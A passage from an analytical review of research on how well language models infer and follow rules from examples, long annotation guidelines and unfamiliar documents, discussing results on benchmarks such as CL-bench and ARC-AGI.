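Even the best model failed to choose the best available action in three cases out of ten, which is far from precise behaviour. The unannounced change explains some of the models' errors. Without it, calibrated accuracy was 6.2 points higher on average, and 14.7 points higher for DeepSeek. Among the six models that had learned something before the change, accuracy fell by an average of 27 points immediately after it, and none fully recovered. But GPT-6 Sol did about equally well with and without the change, so most of its errors must have come from not fully learning even a fixed rule.

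Wang and colleagues suspect that the models choose poor probes. Calibrated accuracy fell by 2.0 points on average when they forced the models to probe more, but rose by 9.4 when they left the completed cases in the context. They conclude that models reason well from good evidence but are bad at acquiring it.

The rule families show why choosing probes is difficult. If the rule is additive, an agent can start from an average case, change one field at a time and see which changes matter. With a conjunctive rule, this method can miss most of the relevant fields, because only the weakest one affects the result. The agent has to raise that field well above its threshold before the others have a visible effect. Even a hundred probes would reveal little about the other fields if the same field were weakest in all of them.

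The higher scores with completed cases are less convincing evidence of good reasoning. Those cases resemble later ones, so a model could improve by copying the action that worked for a similar case, much as GPT-4o relied on nearby examples in *MIRAGE*. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the quality of the probes.

The models' descriptions of the rules were more often incomplete than wrong. When a model named a field as relevant, it was right 68% of the time on average, but it found only 61% of the relevant fields. For changes, the figures were 46% and 26%. In 36% of the episodes where Wang and colleagues could compare a model's descriptions from before and after the change, the two were the same. Reversed effects were harder to notice than replaced fields. Models identified the replaced field and its replacement but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes,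 and noticed the reversal but missed the replacement in only 4.1%. Unlike a replacement, which requires learning something new, a reversal contradicts something the model has already learned, so the model will only discover it by testing the old effect again.

These results are not directly comparable with the near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, and they ran GPT-6 Sol at high rather than maximum effort. The tasks also differ. ARC Prize notes that its games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals, and their rules do not change without warning partway through.

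### Which of the older failures persist?

The leading language models can now infer a new rule from a few examples. In 2023, GPT-4 solved fewer than a third of a sample of ARC puzzles even with *Hypothesis Search*, while the leading models now solve 98.5% of ARC-AGI-1. They also find and act on hidden rules in games that come without demonstrations, so the poor results of smaller models on the procedural tasks in *HERO'S JOURNEY* are not good evidence about the leading models.

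The narrower findings may still be true of the models and prompts that produced them. Most concerned ordinary models that answered directly or reasoned briefly, whereas the new scores come from systems that reason at length, often at considerable cost. Smaller models are still well behind. Qwen3.8-27B solves 87.5% of ARC-AGI-1 but less than half of ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI doesn't measure some older failures. It scores only the output, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model found the intended rule or relied on a coincidental pattern, as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes did in ConceptARC. People can solve its puzzles by eye, so scores on them are also not a good guide to how well a model will do on the largest problems in *InductionBench*, where it has to search through millions of possible sets of rules.

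## Can examples and written instructions together secure precise behaviour?

The rule behind a grid puzzle usually takes a sentence or two to state, and the puzzle's designer picks demonstrations that let people find it. Insurers, tax offices and research groups often sort documents by rules that fill a manual, much of which covers exceptions that a handful of examples would probably miss. The obvious remedy is to add written instructions to the prompt. Whether that is enough depends on what instructions and demonstrations can each convey, and on how reliably models follow instructions many pages long.

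### One rule and its exception

Suppose a shop wants a model to label customer messages "refund" if the customer asks for money back and "other" if not. The one exception is that a request for money back gets the label "credit" if the customer paid with a gift card. Suppose also that 2% of all messages fall under this exception.

If an exception to a rule covers 2% of messages, eight random demonstrations have only a 15% chance of including one of those messages. Without one, the prompt fits the simpler rule, which has no exception, just as well. A model that adopts the simpler rule will be right on 98% of messages and wrong on every one that the exception covers. Even one example of the exception may not be enough. If the message "I bought the blue kettle with a gift card and it leaks, so I want my money back" has the label "credit", the reason could be the gift card, the leak or the kettle.

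An instruction can state the exception for gift cards in one line, but it doesn't settle how to treat a customer who paid half the price with a gift card unless its author thought of that case. A demonstration using a message from such a customer would settle it, and because the instruction already mentions gift cards, the model can probably infer what the demonstration illustrates.

The shop could instead fine-tune a model on 10,000 labelled messages. About 200 of them would involve the exception, perhaps including a few half-and-half payments, so the model could learn the rule without written instructions. But someone who knows the rule would have to label the messages first.

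| What the model receives | The exception | Borderline cases | If the shop changes its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight random demonstrations | Usually missing | Almost always missing | Choose new demonstrations |
| A written instruction | Stated outright | Open, unless the author foresaw them | Edit a line |
| The instruction and a few chosen demonstrations | Stated and illustrated | Settled for the cases shown | Edit a line and check the demonstrations |
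| Fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled messages | About 200 cases | A few cases, if the labels are consistent | Relabel messages and train again |

The model still has to apply the rule in every row, and the words "gift card" might appear only once, in the middle of a long complaint.

### Eight examples and a 77-page guideline

In *When Does In-Context Learning Fall Short and Why?*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied what they call specification-heavy tasks, whose rules take an ordinary person several hours to master. They collected 18 human-labelled datasets. Most involve finding certain names, events or relations in a text and sorting them into fixed categories. For event detection in ACE 2005, for example, a model has to find the words that express an event and classify it as an attack, a transfer of money or something else. The annotators' guideline for this task is 77 pages long. Peng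 and colleagues reduced it to about 200 tokens in the prompt and added eight demonstrations, the number they used for most of the tasks.

They measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the correct labels that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model with 40% precision and 30% recall has an F1 of about 34%. The table gives some of the results for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and for FLAN-UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters. The last column gives the results of the best earlier systems, nearly all fine-tuned models with fewer than a billion parameters.

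| Task | GPT-4, prompted | FLAN-UL2, prompted | FLAN-UL2, fine-tuned | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events (ACE 2005) | 33.7% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 73.5% |
| Relations between people, organisations and places (TACRED) | 25.2% | 2.9% | 72.7% | 76.8% |
| Names in 66 categories (FewNERD) | 52.2% | 1.8% | 67.4% | 68.9% |
| Names in a few broad categories (CoNLL 2003) | 76.0% | 43.0% | 92.5% | 94.6% |
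| Order of events in time (MATRES) | 59.0% | 29.2% | 35.9% | 84.0% |
| Sentiment in five grades (SST-5) | 58.0% | 45.3% | 62.0% | 59.8% |

GPT-4 reached less than half of the best earlier score on 10 of the 18 tasks. It did nearly as well as the best system at grading the sentiment of sentences, which most people could do without a manual. With a few exceptions, GPT-4 and the other prompted models fell further behind on tasks with longer guidelines.

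Peng and colleagues then examined a sample of GPT-4's errors on seven of the tasks. In about 56% of them, GPT-4 had overlooked details in the text. For example, it put "John Deere 435" in the wrong category although the text called it a tractor. Another 29% came from a different understanding of the categories. GPT-4 labelled 87% of money transfers as "transaction", which is a reasonable label but not the one the guideline specifies. A manual can correct this second kind of error, but it can't do much about overlooked details.

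A small experiment supports the finding about overlooked details. Peng and colleagues took 50 texts that GPT-4 had labelled correctly and changed a few words in each so that a different label became correct. GPT-4 gave its old answer for 27 of them. For 18 of those 27, it also gave that answer when given the question without the text. This casts some doubt on GPT-4's original successes too, because it could apparently have labelled at least 18 of the 50 original texts correctly without reading them.

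When Peng and colleagues replaced the bare category names with fuller descriptions, GPT-4's F1 fell by between 0.2 and 1.4 points on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, ACE event detection, which has a 77-page guideline, it rose from 31.2% to 36.9%. These figures hardly support their conclusion that extensive prompts can even hurt. Each comparison used only 100 items, so differences of a point mean very little, the only large change was a gain, and the average over the five tasks rose by 0.6 points. The prompts described only the categories, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-4 would have done with the guideline itself.

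### Was in-context learning at fault?

FLAN-UL2 did very badly when prompted, but after fine-tuning it came close to the best earlier systems on most tasks. Peng and colleagues infer that the model is capable of these tasks and that in-context learning caused the failures.

The first part of this argument is sound. A related model with only 250 million weights reached 62.2% on ACE event detection after fine-tuning, so the tasks don't require a very large network. The second part doesn't follow, because fine-tuning both updated the weights and replaced the eight examples with a whole training set, typically thousands of labelled examples. The fine-tuned model never received the instructions, so whatever it learned of the 77 pages came from the labels of people who had read them.

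Separating the effect of the method from that of the amount of evidence requires comparing fine-tuning and prompting on the same examples. Ghosh and colleagues did this with formal languages and found that fine-tuning did better for most models, so Peng and colleagues may still be partly right. But fine-tuning did not always do better, since a fine-tuned FLAN-UL2 scored 23 points below a prompted GPT-4 on the order of events in time.

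Better evidence comes from another of their experiments, in which they fine-tuned FLAN-UL2 on 17 of the tasks, with varied written instructions, and tested it on the eighteenth with instructions alone. Its F1 rose from 0.5% to 29.0% on ACE event detection and from 1.8% to 38.7% on FewNERD. The model had seen no labelled examples from the task it was tested on, so a lack of them cannot fully explain its original failure. Some of the gain must have come from learning to answer in the required form, since they scored answers by exact matching and a score near zero suggests that most answers were unusable. The 17 tasks also included close relatives of the eighteenth, such as two other event datasets. Even so, it seems that the model had been bad at using such instructions and that training could improve this. Peng and colleagues suggest that developers had neglected these tasks when training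 models to follow instructions.

### Putting the whole guideline in the prompt

In 2023, Peng and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to fit a guideline like that of ACE into a prompt. Context windows have since grown enough to hold one, and several groups have tried. *Can Frontier LLMs Replace Annotators in Biomedical Text Mining?* (2025) describes an early attempt with complete guidelines, one of them 16 pages long, for two biomedical datasets. The team gave this up, probably because the model could not find what it needed in so much text, and instead retrieved the entries that seemed relevant to each case. For a third dataset, they included the whole guideline, which is less than half a page long.

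Retrieval can miss exceptions. A search for entries similar to a message about a leaking kettle may well return the shop's policy on faulty goods but omit the line about gift cards.

A later study, *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), is more favourable to guidelines. It reports evidence that guidelines in the prompt improve a model's annotations, that reasoning models make better use of them, and that an incomplete guideline can be improved with little supervision. The last result matters because guideline writers seldom foresee every case.

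Instructions can also reduce the number of examples that fine-tuning needs. In *Instruction-Tuning LLMs for Event Extraction with Annotation Guidelines* (2025), models trained on 2,000 examples and written descriptions of the event types performed about as well as models trained on the full data. This makes sense if much of a training set normally serves to teach distinctions that a sentence could state.

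### Learning from unfamiliar documents

Annotation guidelines such as ACE's have been public for years, so a model may know parts of them from pretraining. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with 500 contexts that experts invented, altered or took from obscure or very recent sources. These include the legal system of a fictional country, the syntax of a new programming language and the manual of a new product. Inputs average about 10,000 tokens and can reach 65,000. The 1,899 tasks average 16.6 yes-or-no criteria each, and a model solves a task only if GPT-5.1, acting as judge, finds that its answer meets all of them.

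Models need the contexts to solve these tasks. According to *ContextGuard* (2026), GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks when Dou and colleagues removed the contexts. With them, it solved 23.7%, the best result among ten reasoning models, which averaged 17.2%.

In one task, the context contains documentation for a delivery drone fleet's software. A user asks to use a nonexistent function for an urgent delivery of hazardous material. Gemini 3 Pro met two of the four criteria. It correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative workflow left out a mandatory request for airspace and didn't specify which drone to send or where.

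Of each model's failed answers, more than half ignored something in the context, at least 60% misapplied something, and many did both. Between 33% and 46% also broke a format requirement. More reasoning helped only a little. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of tasks at low effort and 23.7% at high effort.

Three of the four task categories require models to apply knowledge, rules or procedures stated in the context. The fourth requires them to discover patterns in data or work within a simulated environment, and the average score there fell to 11.8%, about six points below the others. Dou and colleagues take this as a sign that induction is harder than deduction, but their more detailed results point to another explanation. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks on experimental data, where finding a law matters most, which is well above its overall average. Scores were low on observational data (16.8%) and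 in simulated environments, where most models stayed below 11%. The fourth category also has the longest contexts on average, and all models did worse with longer inputs.

The kind of rule affected results more than whether the task called for induction or deduction. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks about regulations, where a model mostly has to find the right provision and apply it. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks about new mathematical systems.

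### How the newer models do

The AllSpark Team's *Learning to Learn from Context*, published in late September 2026, gives the newest scores on *CL-bench*. A preview version of Tencent's Hy4 solved 27.6% of the tasks, Kimi K3 27.0% and the largest Qwen3.8 model 23.9%. This is modest progress in a year when scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 50% to above 95%. However, the comparison leaves out the leading American models of late 2026, which have improved most on ARC-AGI. Tencent also helped to create *CL-bench*, so it may have focused more on this sort of task than other developers did.

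Hy4 has since improved. The finished model scored 50.00 points on a test of precise instruction following, 19 more than the preview and the best result among the Chinese models, according to 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report from November.

The closest evidence for the leading American models comes from Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first, scoring at least 95% on the criteria in 10.8% of its attempts, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 4.8%. But agents in this test have to investigate a client's records and notice problems the client has missed, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model broke a rule it had been given.

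Scores on *CL-bench* also depend heavily on the judge. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses GPT-5.4 as the judge, reports scores between 1.7% and 6.6% for five models, including 3.7% for GPT-5.4 itself. Dou and colleagues had found more than 90% agreement between GPT-5.1 and two other judges, but an answer must meet every criterion to succeed, so small disagreements can change scores a lot. If a stricter judge has an independent 10% chance of rejecting each criterion that another judge accepts, a successful answer with 17 criteria has only about a one in six chance of remaining successful. The percentages are therefore best used to compare models under the same judge.

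### Finding the rules and then breaking them

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the individual criteria behind these scores. GPT-5.1, at medium reasoning effort, met 76.0% of the criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. Its errors clustered in certain tasks. If they had been independent, it would have solved only about 1% of tasks with 17 criteria.

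Local specifications are rules in the context about how to answer, as distinct from what the answer should contain. In one example, the user asks the model to log anomalies in a stream of events. Somewhere in 40,000 tokens of documentation, a rule requires an exact warning phrase whenever an event number is missing. A model that notices the missing number but leaves out the phrase fails the task. Users' questions give no hint of 76.7% of the specifications, including this one. Yet 95.5% can be traced to the context. The context states 71.6% explicitly, and only 2.0% have to be inferred from examples.

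When GPT-5.1 failed a task by a single criterion, that criterion was a specification 75.3% of the time. Zhong and colleagues conclude that acquiring specifications is a key bottleneck. But in their data, GPT-5.1's success rate averaged about 77% across the different kinds of specification, almost the same as its rate on all criteria. Specifications cause many failures mainly because they are so common (at least 55% of all criteria), not because any one is unusually hard to follow.

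To test their diagnosis, Zhong and colleagues had the model work in four steps. It listed the rules it found in the context, used the list to write an answer, checked the draft against each rule and fixed any errors. GPT-5.1's score rose from 22.6% to 28.1%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 14.1% to 19.4%. Extra computation doesn't explain these gains, since a general critique of the draft using the same amount of computation didn't improve scores, and lists of rules from other tasks lowered them. The best of twelve existing methods, several of which retrieve relevant passages, improved on the plain prompt by less than a point.

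Although GPT-5.1 had not seen the scoring criteria, the lists covered 94.4% of the specifications the judge later used to score the answer. The final answers met only about 82% of those specifications. So the model found most of the rules but failed to follow some of them, even with the list available and a round of checking. GPT-4 had similar trouble following its own grammars for MiniSCAN until an interpreter applied them. On the tasks here, a program could check for an exact warning phrase, but it could hardly check whether a legal opinion has weighed the right precedents.

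The AllSpark Team trained the model instead of changing the prompt. They had a language model rewrite 3,515 public documents with different names and numbers, because a model may otherwise answer from memory. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without the document, but scored nearly zero once the standard had new names and numbers. A Qwen model with 2.4 trillion weights wrote reasoning and answers for questions about the rewritten documents. Training a Qwen model with 35 billion weights on about 10,000 of these questions raised its score on *CL-bench* from 13.7% to 22.8%, and reinforcement learning brought it to 24.6%, slightly above the larger model's score.

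This supports Peng and colleagues' suggestion that models are poor at such tasks partly because developers have not trained them for it. The training documents followed the categories of *CL-bench*, so part of the gain may be specific to that test. But after the first stage of training, the model also improved by 14 points on IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, and by 16 points on ARC-AGI-1. Reinforcement learning then reversed most of the gain on ARC-AGI-1, so getting better at following a document's rules did not reliably make the model better at working out rules from examples.
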